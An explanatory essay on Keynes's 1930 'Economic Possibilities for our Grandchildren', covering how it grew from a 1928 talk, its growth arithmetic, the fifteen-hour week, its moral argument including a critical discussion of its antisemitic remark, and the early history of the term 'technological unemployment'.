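# Keynes's "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930): Argument, Setting and Forecasts

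## How the essay came to be written, 1928 to 1931

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946). Keynes predicts that within a hundred years people in "progressive countries" will be four to eight times better off, that the struggle for subsistence will be over or nearly over, and that a fifteen-hour working week may be enough. He was forty-seven when the essay appeared and had been well known since 1919, when he published a book against the peace treaty with Germany. By 1930 he edited Britain's leading economics journal and managed the finances of King's College, Cambridge. He published the essay in the weekly *The Nation and Athenaeum*, of which he had been chairman and chief proprietor since 1923, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Mathematician, Statesman, Philosopher*.

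Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in March 1928, nineteen months before the Wall Street crash, so its central idea cannot have come from the crash. Commentators often describe the essay as a product of the Great Depression, and the printed version gives that impression because its first page is about the slump.

### From a school talk to a book

Most of the dates come from Keynes's papers, now at King's College. According to Chadwyck-Healey's *A catalogue of the papers of John Maynard Keynes* (1995), he spoke from handwritten notes to the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' boarding school, on 17 March 1928, and to the Political Economy Club on 22 October. He used the material again on 31 May 1930 for "The Society", the Cambridge discussion club better known as the Apostles, and ten days later in Madrid. The New York Review of Books gives a different first audience, the Chameleon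 Club at Cambridge in 1928. The catalogue entry does not list that club, but it may have heard the talk, since in Keynes's *Collected Writings* the editors mention "several small societies" in 1928 and name only two. Winchester is the earliest dated reading.

Keynes turned the notes into something close to an essay for his Madrid lecture. Sellarès (2020), in *Keynes en Madrid y la "delightful people"*, recounts the visit using the letters and drafts. A committee for Anglo-Spanish friendship, under the Duke of Alba, brought well-known speakers to Madrid and usually paid them eighty pounds. The musicologist J. B. Trend suggested Keynes, and the British ambassador, Sir George Grahame, made the arrangements. Keynes asked Grahame whether a "fanciful" paper would suit the audience better than a technical one. Grahame thought it would, and Keynes went back to his talk from two years earlier. He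 gave the lecture on the evening of 10 June 1930 at the Residencia de Estudiantes, a student residence modelled on the Oxford and Cambridge colleges. Fernández Fernández-Cuesta (2011), in *Siempre Keynes*, recalls that the Madrid papers called it *amena* (entertaining).

These origins affect how much weight to give the essay's numbers. Keynes wrote it for schoolboys, clubs and a polite audience abroad, and his biographer Robert Skidelsky, whom Sellarès quotes, judged it "a provocation, a jeu d'esprit". But Keynes kept using it for more than three years, printed it twice, and put it at the end of a book of his best journalism, so he can hardly have thought of it as a mere joke.

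Sellarès found several differences between the drafts and the final text. The lecture was titled "Possible Economic Situation of our Grandchildren", as in the Spanish version, though the cataloguers use the familiar title for the notes and the typescript. In Madrid Keynes told his hosts that in the coming golden age Spain might return "as a leader of the arts of civilization and of life", and that its traditions would stand the strain better than those of northern Europe or the United States. He cut this compliment before publication. A draft has lilies of the valley that simply enjoy breathing the air, whereas the published essay praises "the lilies of the field who toil not", after the Gospel of Matthew, so the biblical allusion came late. Sellarès nevertheless concludes, after comparing the drafts with the newspaper reports and a Spanish summary of 1932, that Keynes made essentially the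 same argument in Madrid as in the published essay.

Keynes published the essay in *The Nation and Athenaeum* in two instalments, on 11 and 18 October 1930. He reprinted it in *Essays in Persuasion* (1931), a collection that covers the peace treaty, inflation, the gold standard and party politics, and ends with a part called "The Future". The only other piece in that part is "Clissold" (1927), on a novel by H. G. Wells.

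### What the slump can have added

Parts of the printed text must date from 1930. Keynes writes of "the prevailing world depression", cites British industrial output for 1929, and compares foreign balances for "last year", meaning 1929. He could not have read those sentences to Winchester schoolboys in March 1928. The long view of the next hundred years, which is the subject of the title, does not depend on the slump and could have been written before it.

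It is harder to tell how much else changed. In *What is Technological Unemployment*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) describe the essay in their main text as written during the downturn, but give its earlier history in a footnote. They add there that it is unclear whether the crash altered Keynes's ideas, because only one version reached print. The Spanish summary is a second, brief printed source, however, and the manuscripts survive. Sellarès compares the Madrid lecture of June 1930 with the text of that October, but both came after the crash, so comparing them reveals little about what changed between 1928 and 1930. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* says Keynes revised the essay for two years. This is plausible, though the catalogue shows a talk that he took up again when somebody asked for one rather than a text he worked on steadily.

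Nor can a reader date a passage to 1930 just because it deals with unemployment. Britain had plenty of that in 1928.

### Britain from the return to gold to the slump

Ministry of Labour figures show that roughly one in ten workers covered by the national insurance scheme was unemployed in an ordinary year between 1923 and 1929. The rate had been considerably higher in 1921. Unemployment was highest in coal, cotton, shipbuilding and other trades that depended on exports.

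Keynes blamed much of this on monetary policy. In April 1925 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, put the pound back on the gold standard at its pre-war value of $4.86. Keynes thought this about 10 per cent too high. An overvalued pound made British goods expensive abroad unless employers cut money wages to match, and workers resisted such cuts, as the coal dispute and general strike of 1926 showed. It also limited the Bank of England's ability to cut interest rates, since low rates in London would send gold to countries with higher ones. Keynes argued against the decision throughout 1925, in articles such as "Is the Pound Overvalued?" and in *The Economic Consequences of Mr Churchill*.

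The world slump then hit an economy that was already weak. British exports fell from £729 million in 1929 to about £570 million in 1930. Registered unemployment rose from about one and a half million at the start of 1930 to about two and a half million at the end, or roughly one insured worker in five. Keynes was closely involved in the official response. Chadwyck-Healey lists his papers from the Macmillan Committee on finance and industry, including notes of its discussions in February and March, and from a committee of economists that advised the government between August and October. He also wrote an article that year called "The Great Slump of 1930". The essay came out in October, after he had spent the year on immediate problems. His interest in 2030 was therefore not a sign of indifference to the present, and he says in the essay that he wants to "disembarrass" himself of short views.

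### Growing pains

The essay opens with the view, common at the time, that the great progress of the nineteenth century had ended and that, in Britain at least, the next ten years were more likely to bring decline than improvement. Keynes calls this "a wildly mistaken interpretation". He says Britain is suffering from growing pains, not the rheumatics of old age, and gives three causes.

Keynes gives three causes for the economic troubles of the time. The first is that technical efficiency has risen faster than the economy can absorb the labour it sets free. Later in the essay he calls the result technological unemployment. The second is that the standard of life has improved "a little too quick". He does not explain this, but he probably means only that industries and habits take time to adjust. The third is that the world's banking system has kept the rate of interest from falling as fast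 as equilibrium requires.

That last clause summarises the theory of *A Treatise on Money*, Keynes's two-volume work published in the same month. The *Treatise* describes a "natural" rate of interest at which businesses want to invest as much as the public wants to save. If the market rate stays above it, investment falls short of saving, and spending on firms' goods falls short of what they cost to produce. Firms sell at a loss, then cut output and dismiss workers. The cure is cheaper long-term borrowing, which central banks defending their gold were slow to bring about. The Bank of England had cut its short-term rate from 6½ per cent in the autumn of 1929 to 3 per cent by May 1930, but the yield on long-dated government bonds had barely moved.

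Keynes then puts a price on the muddle. The pound had 20 shillings of 12 pence each, 240 pence in all. Britain, he says, is throwing away one shilling and sixpence in every pound it might earn:

1s. 6d. = 18 pence, and 18 ÷ 240 = 0.075, or 7½ per cent of national income.

That leaves 18s. 6d. of the pound, or 222 of its 240 pence. Keynes offers the consolation that this is as much as the full pound would have been "five or six years ago". If 222 pence now equals the whole potential income of five or six years earlier, potential income has since risen by about 8 per cent (240 ÷ 222), or between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate, even a bad slump sets a country back about half a decade, a small part of a hundred years.

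The arithmetic is sound, but Keynes does not show how he reached the 7½ per cent, and it looks low beside an unemployment rate that was heading for 20 per cent. The gap narrows if some unemployment is normal and the unemployed would have produced less than the average worker. The figure is a reasonable measure of the waste in 1929 or early 1930, but the slump had two more years to run, and by 1932 the same figure would have been far too small.

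Keynes also supports his optimism by noting that British industry produced more in 1929 than ever before, and that the country's surplus available for new foreign investment was 50 per cent larger than that of the United States. He then mocks the admirers of France, which seemed to have escaped the slump. Britain could imitate France, he says, by halving wages, repudiating four-fifths of the national debt and hoarding gold instead of lending it at 6 per cent or more. The remark about debt refers to France's decision in 1928 to fix the franc at a fifth of its pre-war gold value, which meant that anyone who had lent to the state in old francs lost most of the money.

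### The two pessimisms

Keynes argues against "two opposed errors of pessimism". He describes each in a single clause without naming anyone who held it, so some background on what these pessimists believed is useful.

The revolutionaries held that things were so bad that only violent change could help. They had a serious argument, since mass unemployment had lasted for ten years in Britain, through good times and bad for world trade, and had now spread to the United States, the richest country on earth. A follower of Marx would have expected this. As Küsters and Schneider summarise him, Marx thought that capitalism both produces and depends on a reserve of unemployed workers, and that machines cause misery because they are used for profit, not because of what they are. On that view, a lower interest rate or a road-building programme would not remove the cause of unemployment.

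In Keynes's account, the reactionaries thought the balance of economic and social life "so precarious that we must risk no experiments". They too had a case, because Britain lived by trade and lending, and both depended on foreigners' trust in the pound. A government that borrowed heavily for public works might frighten foreigners into withdrawing their money. The borrowing might also do no good at home, since the Treasury had argued in 1929 that it would mostly take capital away from private business. The reactionaries could point to September 1931, when Britain had to leave the gold standard after a run on sterling that worries over the budget had made worse. But Britain recovered sooner than the countries that stayed on gold, which fit Keynes's view better than theirs.

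His own politics lay between the two. Ten days after the Winchester talk he was drafting a speech in favour of a National Investment Board, a public body to direct capital spending, and that August he made notes for a debate at the Liberal summer school on whether the socialist remedy was better than the Liberal one. In the essay he says that both camps have mistaken a disturbance for the trend, and he predicts that both will turn out wrong "in our own time". He does not answer either camp on policy, and devotes the rest of the essay to the trend.

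### Between two books

Keynes was correcting the last proofs of the *Treatise* in the days before he read the essay to the Apostles; some sheets are stamped 26 and 28 May 1930. Six years later he published *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, which founded modern macroeconomics and replaced much of the *Treatise*. The Danish economist Jespersen, in *Keynes in transition*, reads the essay as written "mid-stream" between the two books.

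Jespersen's main evidence is a passage near the end of the essay, where Keynes calls the love of money a disgusting morbidity and then says that avarice, usury and precaution must remain "our gods" for at least another hundred years. Jespersen attributes the contradiction to the economics Keynes still held. In that view, saving is the source of investment, so the thrift of the rich pays for the machines that will one day end scarcity, and society has to tolerate the motives behind that thrift. The *General Theory* reverses the order. Total spending on consumption and investment, which Keynes there calls effective demand, determines output and income, and saving follows from income. This removes the economic justification for greed. Jespersen adds that, in the later book, redistributing income and wealth shortens the wait for material saturation from a hundred years to about twenty-five.

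This fits the closing pages well. Keynes lists the rate of accumulation among the conditions for reaching "economic bliss", and says that it "will easily look after itself" if population, peace and science are in order. An economist who already feared that too much saving could depress an economy permanently would not have written that so lightly. The opening pages fit less well. Jespersen takes Keynes to be blaming the slump on technological unemployment and passes over the clause about interest rates, which rests on the idea that people may save without anyone investing. Keynes had therefore already separated saving from investment when explaining a slump, but by 1930 he had not extended the separation to the long run, which is the subject of most of the essay.

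## Keynes's argument, step by step

### Four thousand years with little change

Keynes begins his forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* with history. He writes that the standard of life of the average person in the civilised centres of the earth did not change greatly between about 2000 BC and AD 1700. He does not define "standard of life", but readers usually take it to mean income or output per person. There were plagues, wars and golden intervals. He estimates that some periods were perhaps 50 per cent better than others, and at the utmost twice as good. Even a doubling over four thousand years means growth of less than 0.02 per cent a year.

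Keynes blames the slow progress before 1700 on a lack of important inventions and a failure of capital to accumulate. People at the dawn of history already had fire, wheat, the plough, the wheel, the sail, banking and mathematics, and by 1700 their descendants had added surprisingly little. Capital began to grow in the sixteenth century, when gold and silver from Spanish America pushed up European prices and, with them, profits. Keynes gives his reasons for believing this in the *Treatise*, not in the essay, as Bibow (2024) notes in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*. The *Treatise* describes a "profit inflation", in which prices rise faster than costs, so merchants and producers have more to reinvest.

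Inventions followed, and were in "full flood" from about 1800. Keynes thinks the average standard of life in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold by 1930, even though a much larger population had needed houses and machines. He cites no statistics. A fourfold rise works out at 0.6 per cent a year if spread over the whole period since 1700, or about 1.1 per cent if nearly all of it came after 1800.

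### Compound growth and Drake's treasure

Keynes then argues that growth will continue, and faster than this. He expects population to grow more slowly, so more of each year's new capital can go towards increasing the equipment per head. He also thinks technology is improving faster than ever. He notes that American factory output per head rose by 40 per cent between 1919 and 1925, or 5.8 per cent a year. For Europe he claims only "more than 1 per cent" a year. Within "our own lifetimes", he says, people may be able to do all the farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort.

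His arithmetic is a little loose. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year will, he says, be half as large again after twenty years and seven and a half times as large after a century. The exact figures are:

1.02²⁰ = 1.49 and 1.02¹⁰⁰ = 7.24

Keynes probably rounded the first figure to 1.5 and compounded it over five twenty-year periods, which gives 7.6. The difference does not affect his argument.

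The essay's best-known sum is further out. In 1580 Francis Drake came home with treasure taken from Spain, and Queen Elizabeth put about £40,000 of her share into the Levant Company, whose profits later founded the East India Company. Keynes says that £40,000 growing at 3¼ per cent a year would by his own day have become £4 billion, which was the estimated value of all Britain's foreign investments. But 350 years at that rate give:

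£40,000 × 1.0325³⁵⁰ ≈ £2.9 billion

To reach £4 billion by 1930, the money had to grow at just over 3.3 per cent a year; at Keynes's lower rate, it would have taken until 1940. Keynes also says that Britain had been leaving half its foreign income to accumulate for "about 250 years", which does not fit a start in 1580. The story illustrates compounding well but is weak evidence for anything else. Foreign investments could grow faster than the economy for centuries because they started from almost nothing, but incomes per head cannot.

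The forecast itself needs much less: a four- to eightfold rise in a century takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Keynes does not show how he got there. Technical efficiency rising at 1 per cent would by itself multiply incomes by 2.7. Later growth theory has a simple way to add the contribution of capital:

growth of output per head = growth of efficiency + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per head)

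If capital earns a third of income and population is stable, Keynes's figures imply that income per head grows by 1 + (⅓ × 2), or about 1.7 per cent a year, and rises about fivefold in a century. If population grows by half a per cent a year, the rise is about 4.4-fold. Both results fall within his range. In Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a volume of responses by economists, Lee Ohanian points out that the theory behind this calculation did not exist in the 1930s. Keynes was guessing, but he used the right variables.

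### Needs that people can satisfy

Keynes divides needs into two classes to answer the objection that an eightfold rise in income would solve nothing if wants rose eightfold too. Absolute needs are those we feel "whatever the situation of our fellow human beings may be". Hunger would be an example, though he gives none. Relative needs are those we feel only because meeting them lifts us above other people. These may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But people may meet their absolute needs "much sooner perhaps than we are all of us aware of", in the sense that they would rather give their further energies to non-economic purposes.

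This test is modest, since people need only value another hour of earning less than an hour of something else, even if they don't have everything they would like. Keynes concludes that within a century people may have solved the economic problem, or at least have the solution in sight, provided that they avoid major wars and population does not rise much. He defines the economic problem as the struggle for subsistence, so a man who works late to buy a better car than his neighbour's is not a counterexample. Even if relative needs kept a whole nation working long hours, the conclusion would still hold, though people would not have the leisure Keynes hoped for.

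The reasoning has two weaknesses. First, some needs depend on what other people have without involving any wish to outdo them, and these don't clearly fit Keynes's classes. In Pecchi and Piga's volume, Robert Frank makes this point about the demand for quality, arguing that people judge whether a thing is good by comparing it with what is around them, whether or not they care about status. Second, Jean-Paul Fitoussi argues in the same volume that even absolute needs change as society does, because meeting them is part of belonging to it.

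Keynes also moves quickly from people being better off "on the average" to everyone having enough. Robert Solow, in the same volume, is too harsh when he complains of Keynes's "utter lack of interest in distributional matters", because Keynes expects "ever larger and larger classes and groups of people" to be freed from economic necessity and looks forward to discarding unjust customs that affect the distribution of wealth. But he never explains how an eightfold rise in the average standard of living would reach the poorest.

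### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes's famous fifteen-hour week comes in a paragraph about what people will need in order to be content. "For many ages to come", he writes, the old Adam will be so strong in us that everybody will want some work. (The old Adam is a traditional Christian phrase for unreformed human nature, and God condemned Adam to toil.) People will do more for themselves than the rich do now, and will be glad of small duties and routines. Beyond that, they will try to "spread the bread thin on the butter", sharing the remaining work as widely as they can. He thinks that working three hours a day, or fifteen a week, could delay "the problem" for a long time, because that much work would satisfy most people.

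The "problem" is how to fill one's time. Keynes proposes short shifts as a ration of work for people who would be unhappy without any. He does not calculate how much labour the economy of 2030 will require, but if fifteen hours only postpones the problem, he presumably expects the amount to keep shrinking. Pecchi and Piga describe the forecast as an income effect, meaning that better-paid people choose more leisure. That idea appears in his test for absolute needs, but the fifteen-hour paragraph is about sharing work and does not mention pay.

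The paragraph also gives no date. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, gives the usual reading, that Keynes thought people would work only fifteen hours a week by 2030. Bibow objects that "for many ages to come" suggests a gradual process with no fixed endpoint, and that Keynes did not expect a fifteen-hour norm by then. The wording supports Bibow, but Keynes opens this half of the essay by asking the reader to imagine life "a hundred years hence", and he never says that he has moved to a later date. The fifteen-hour week is best read as his picture of life once the economic problem is solved, which he thought might happen by 2030.

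It matters which reading is right, because the two forecasts together ask for a great deal. Income per person is output per hour, times hours per worker, times the share of people who work. If that share stays the same and the working week starts at about 48 hours, output per hour has to rise as follows:

| Income after 100 years | Working week | Rise in output per hour | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
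| 4 times | 48 hours | 4-fold | 1.4% |
| 8 times | 48 hours | 8-fold | 2.1% |
| 4 times | 15 hours | 13-fold | 2.6% |
| 8 times | 15 hours | 26-fold | 3.3% |

The choice of starting hours makes little difference. AIER, an American economic research institute, estimates that British workers around 1930 had 65.5 hours of leisure in a waking week of 112 hours, which leaves 46.5 for work and lowers the last figure to 25-fold. Spreading the work among more people would reduce the required rise somewhat, to 19-fold, or 3 per cent a year, if the share of the population at work rose from 45 to 60 per cent.

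Keynes never does this calculation. If output per hour rose only eightfold, a fifteen-hour week would leave people just two and a half times better off. He may have thought faster growth possible. He calls "far greater progress" than eightfold a possibility, and cutting the effort in farming, mining and manufacturing to a quarter within, say, forty years would mean productivity growth of about 3.5 per cent a year in those industries. Or he may have expected the short week at a later date. At 2.1 per cent a year, output per hour would be 26 times its 1930 level in the 2080s, which is compatible with Bibow's reading.

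### The dread of leisure

Most of the second half of the essay is about whether people will enjoy any of this, and Keynes is gloomier here than his reputation suggests. He argues that evolution has shaped human impulses to solve the economic problem, so people will lose their traditional purpose if they solve it. He thinks "with dread" of the habits that ordinary people may have to drop within a few decades, and he expects something like a general nervous breakdown. He quotes the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever and to hearing the heavens ring with psalms, though she would have no part in the singing. Keynes comments that life will be tolerable only for those who do the singing, "and how few of us can sing!"

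Keynes takes his evidence from people who already have leisure. He says the wives of the well-to-do in England and America suffer breakdowns because wealth has taken away their cooking, cleaning and mending, and they can find nothing more amusing to do. He calls the idle rich "our advance guard" in the promised land and judges that most of them have "failed disastrously".

This is a narrow sample. Prosperous wives in 1930 had lost their household tasks, but employers and professions also kept many of them out of paid work, so their unhappiness may have come from exclusion as much as from leisure. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, also in Pecchi and Piga's volume, argue that English gentlemen had every reason to take their wealth as free time because they lived on property, whereas most rich people of the future would have to earn their incomes and would lose a lot of income for each hour off.

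Keynes has a fair answer to part of this. He uses the rich as a warning, and says that "with a little more experience" everyone else will use abundance "quite differently". He also limits his verdict to those with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties". They lack a role, and in the next paragraph of his essay he tries to supply one through small tasks and short shifts. Becker and Rayo's point still counts against his expectations about hours, because he never considers how much income high earners would give up by taking more leisure.

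### Money and the cat's kittens

Keynes expects "great changes in the code of morals" once accumulating wealth no longer matters much to society. He distinguishes the love of money as a means to the enjoyments of life, which he accepts, from the love of money as a possession, which he calls a "disgusting morbidity". He predicts that people will come to see this love of possession as a matter for specialists in mental disease.

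Keynes traces the love of money to a more general trait, purposiveness, by which he means caring more about the remote results of our actions than about their own quality or their immediate effects. The purposive man does not love his cat, only her kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on "to the end of cat-dom". His jam is always for tomorrow. Keynes thinks such a man is trying to win a false immortality for what he does. He also quotes a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a professor owes his tailor £2,000 and persuades him, as he does every year, to wait another year for double. The tailor will never see the money. The scene is a comic version of the Drake story, and it shows that compound interest makes a nation rich only if somebody eventually spends the proceeds.

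Milne (2023), in *Keynes and the Otium of the Masses*, treats this half of the essay as the main point and reads the whole as a polemic against valuing means as if they were ends. That reading fits the passage about the kittens better than it fits the growth forecast, which Keynes introduces with the words "I would predict". The ideal was not new. In 1848 John Stuart Mill described a stationary state in which capital and population stop growing and people improve the "Art of Living" instead, and Pecchi and Piga are surprised that Keynes does not mention him.

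Pecchi and Piga also think that Keynes misjudged the people he attacked. They quote his teacher Alfred Marshall, who held that the best businessmen want money chiefly as proof of their success. Keynes could reply that this is still purposiveness, but Marshall's businessmen enjoy the pursuit itself, and Keynes praises people who take direct enjoyment in things. Fitoussi objects that concern for the future is a moral strength, because it can lead people to care for later generations. Keynes allows for some of this, since he thinks people will still have good reason to plan for the economic future of others when they no longer need to plan for their own.

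### The remark about Jews, and Milanovic's extension of it

Directly after the tailor passage, Keynes says it is perhaps no accident that "the race which did most to bring the promise of immortality" into religion has also done most for compound interest and "particularly loves" it. He means the Jews, and he is repeating the old stereotype of the Jewish usurer. Bibow calls the remark "regrettable and flawed" as well as antisemitic. Keynes made the same association in a sketch of Albert Einstein, quoted in Tablet's *On John Maynard Keynes 130th Birthday*, where he approves of the kind of Jews who "have not sublimated immortality into compound interest".

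Historians disagree about how deep the prejudice went. Fiorito's *On John Maynard Keynes's Anti-Semitism Once Again* (2015) surveys the debate. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it "club anti-Semitism", a social dislike far from the hatred of some contemporaries, while Melvin Reder thought Keynes was well aware of his prejudice and able to combine it with close Jewish friendships. Fiorito also prints denials by two people who knew Keynes. The economist Richard Kahn, an observant Jew, said his own friendship with Keynes was the best comment. Bertrand Russell drafted a reply saying that the quoted passages disappointed and surprised him, then wrote another insisting that Keynes "loathed anti-Semitism". Such testimony may show how Keynes treated his friends, but it doesn't change what he published. *Essays in Persuasion* contains another remark about Jewish avarice, in an essay on Russia.

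The remark is also poor history. The Hebrew Bible says little about an afterlife. It also forbids Israelites to charge one another interest, so the rule against usury that Keynes praises a few lines later comes partly from Jewish law. The remark is unnecessary to his argument, since he has already said that nature gave purposiveness to "almost all of us".

The economist Branko Milanovic sympathises with Keynes and takes his argument a step further in *Quelle utilité des religions abrahamiques dans un monde d'abondance ?* (2026), the French translation of a note he published in English that September. He argues that accumulating capital requires people to put off pleasure, which he thinks is unnatural, and that Judaism, Christianity and Islam trained them to do it by promising rewards after death. In his view, when abundance arrives, both saving and the religions that taught it lose their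 purpose. Milanovic suggests that Keynes held back from saying so because of opinion in 1930s Britain and his semi-official position.

The text only partly supports this. Keynes treats the wish for immortality as a fault, but he then looks forward to a return to principles of "religion and traditional virtue". He expects people to regard avarice and usury as wrong again, and to think it wise to take little thought for the morrow. He prefers the religion of the Sermon on the Mount to the religion of future reward. Milanovic also goes too far when he says investment will no longer be necessary. As Bibow points out, an economy whose capital has stopped growing must still replace what wears out.

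### Another century of avarice, then bliss

Keynes then postpones this moral reform for at least another century, because "foul is useful and fair is not". He had given the economic reasoning in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), in a passage that Bibow quotes. In the nineteenth century, much of society's growing income went to the people least likely to consume it, and the new rich preferred the power that investing gave them to the pleasure of spending. Keynes thought the resulting accumulation was the main justification of capitalism, and that justification lapses once there is enough capital.

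Keynes says four things will set the pace of progress. The first is the power to control population, since a growing population needs more equipment just to keep the amount per person the same. (Keynes later served as a director of the Eugenics Society and cared about the makeup of the population as well as its size, but here he mentions only its growth.) The second is the avoidance of wars and civil dissensions. The third is a willingness to leave to science the matters that properly belong to it, though he doesn't say which those are. The fourth is the rate of accumulation, which he expects to look after itself.

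He calls the destination "economic bliss", and the word has a probable source. In December 1928 the young Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave the name Bliss to the highest rate of enjoyment that a community can obtain, and concluded that it must save enough to reach that level or come ever closer to it. His rule is:

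saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment

Keynes gave Ramsey a short proof of the rule. Suppose a nation saves £1 less this year. It gains the enjoyment that £1 buys, which is the marginal utility of consumption. But if it normally saves £z a year, it will reach Bliss 1/z of a year later, and so it loses 1/z of the yearly difference between Bliss and its present enjoyment. Under the best plan the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both sides by z gives the rule. On Ramsey's illustrative figures, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, far more than anyone would normally suggest.

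Attanasio (2015), in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, notes that Keynes was Ramsey's colleague and the editor who published him. Keynes therefore knew this technical use of "bliss" well before he printed the essay. Their assumptions also match, since Ramsey holds population constant and supposes that no disaster destroys what people have saved. The debt is likely but unproven, because Keynes does not name Ramsey, "bliss" is an ordinary word, and Keynes gave the first version of his talk nine months before Ramsey's paper appeared.

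Ramsey and Keynes differ on the value of the future. Ramsey calls it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, so the nation in his model must save heavily. Keynes accepts that saving is necessary for another century, but he compares a person who lives for later enjoyments to someone who never gets to eat his jam.

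## Technological unemployment: where the term came from and whether it is temporary

### Slichter's word

Keynes's own wording suggests that he did not invent the term "technological unemployment", though he often gets the credit for it. He calls it "a new disease" whose name some readers may not have heard yet, which implies that others had. Küsters and Schneider trace the term to Sumner Slichter, an American labour economist then at Cornell University, who used it in *The New Republic* on 8 February 1928. Slichter wrote that unemployment at the time had two main causes, "one cyclical and the other technological". He put "technological" in inverted commas when he attached it to "unemployment", as writers do with a usage they expect to look odd.

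Küsters and Schneider say only that the article "may predate" Keynes's first use. It appeared more than five weeks before the Winchester talk of 17 March 1928, so only an earlier, undated talk could give Keynes priority. They found no older use, and none before the 1930s in twelve leading economics journals, though an older one could still turn up in a newspaper or trade magazine. Keynes's handwritten notes of 1928 could show whether he was using the term by then. If they contain it, he either picked it up from America within weeks (he wrote for *The New Republic*) or arrived at it independently. If it appears only in the drafts of 1930, he probably took it from a debate then two years old.

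### The American worry

The idea of technological unemployment was familiar before it had a name. In a 1927 speech, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, the US Secretary of Labor, James J. Davis, described a machine that let one man make as many bottles as 41 had made by hand. He said that in the long run new industries had always taken in the workers machines displaced, but that lately machinery had been developing faster than new industries. Keynes's definition rests on the same comparison. Davis denied being an alarmist, saying that people had once feared the sewing machine would starve seamstresses, but thousands more of them had ended up with work because of it. He also asked, however, whether machinery was creating "a permanent jobless class".

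In October 1927, The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* reported that American factories employed about 10 per cent fewer workers than in 1919, and that the decline had begun before output weakened. Keynes's figure of a 40 per cent rise in American factory output per head covers nearly the same years, so he and the Americans were looking at the same change. The magazine could not work out where the missing workers had gone, because railways, mines and farms were cutting jobs too, and it doubted that shops and advertising had taken in so many.

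Nobody could check, because the United States had no reliable unemployment figures. *The new industrial revolution and wages* gives estimates for early 1928 that range from the Department of Labor's 1,874,050, which the book calls absurd, to 4 million from a private bureau in New York. On 26 February 1928 the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*. Within five years the subject had its own literature. A contribution to Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* lists articles in half a dozen journals and a popular treatment in *Fortune* titled "Obsolete Men".

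Later evidence makes the worry of 1927 look premature. Conversable Economist cites a historical estimate of 3.9 per cent unemployment for that year. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Küsters and Schneider quote, judged in 1939 that the American economy of the 1920s had absorbed far more people than technology had put out of work. Most of the missing factory workers, or others in their place, must have found jobs.

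### A comparison of two rates

In Keynes's definition, technological unemployment arises when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". Take a workforce of 1,000 in which everybody has a job. Each year new methods displace 20 people, and new uses for labour absorb 15:

jobless at the end of the year = jobless at the start + 20 − 15

The number of jobless people grows by 5 a year and reaches 50, or 5 per cent of the workforce, after ten years. Suppose that new uses for labour then absorb 20 people a year, as many as labour-saving methods displace. The number of jobless people stays at 50. It falls only once absorption exceeds displacement, and if absorption rises to 25 a year, it takes another ten years to reach zero.

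The steady pool of 50 also shows that "temporary" can have two meanings. With 20 people entering and 20 leaving each year, the average spell without work lasts two and a half years (50 ÷ 20), so unemployment is temporary for each person but permanent for the economy. Schumpeter described technological unemployment in roughly this way, but few economists make clear which meaning they intend. Küsters and Schneider read 133 journal articles that use the term "technological unemployment" and found that 85 don't define it and 95 don't indicate how long it lasts. Nearly three-quarters of the articles accept that it is possible and only four deny it, but since so many leave it undefined, they may not all mean the same thing.

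Cyclical unemployment comes from a slump in spending and ends when spending recovers. As Norman Simler pointed out in 1964, a worker who loses a job in a slump can take a new one without retraining, whereas a worker replaced by a machine may have to change trades. A rough way to distinguish the two kinds of unemployment is to look at output, which falls with employment in a slump but holds up when technology is eliminating jobs. By this test, American unemployment in the mid-1920s looks technological. So does British unemployment in 1929, when industrial output reached a record with about one insured worker in ten unemployed, although the overvalued pound explains much of that unemployment. The test is less useful when one kind of unemployment contributes to the other. The New Republic suspected that lost factory wages had already reduced spending and slowed trade, and by October 1930 Keynes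 was writing about a country that had both kinds.

### What could close the gap

Keynes calls technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and then says that mankind is solving its economic problem. He names no mechanism that would bring the discovery of new uses for labour back in line with the pace at which labour is saved. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had offered one in 1803. He argued that building machines takes labour and that cheaper goods leave buyers with money for other things, so displaced workers suffer only a "transient evil". David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the period, broadly agreed until 1821, when he added a chapter to his *Principles* arguing that money spent on machinery may come out of the fund that pays wages, and so leave part of the population without work.

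The record up to 1930 supported Say's view. After more than a century of mechanisation, Britain had several times as many people in work as in 1800, at much higher wages. If new uses for labour had regularly fallen short of the jobs lost to machines, the unemployed would have outnumbered the employed long before Keynes was born.

Slichter nevertheless expected the problem to "be with us permanently". He argued that machines had always displaced workers, but violent booms and slumps had hidden the fact, and now that business cycles were coming under control it would stay visible. He considered lower wages, lower prices and easier credit as remedies but found none satisfactory. His premise about business cycles proved false within two years. The rest of his case is stronger, since nothing obvious ties the pace of invention to the pace at which employers find new uses for people, and a standing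 pool of displaced workers is compatible with everything Say described. By 1932 Slichter was proposing a dismissal wage, which firms would pay to workers they replaced with machines. That year Alvin Hansen replied, in effect, that technological unemployment results from wages adjusting too slowly, and that sufficiently flexible wages would make it impossible.

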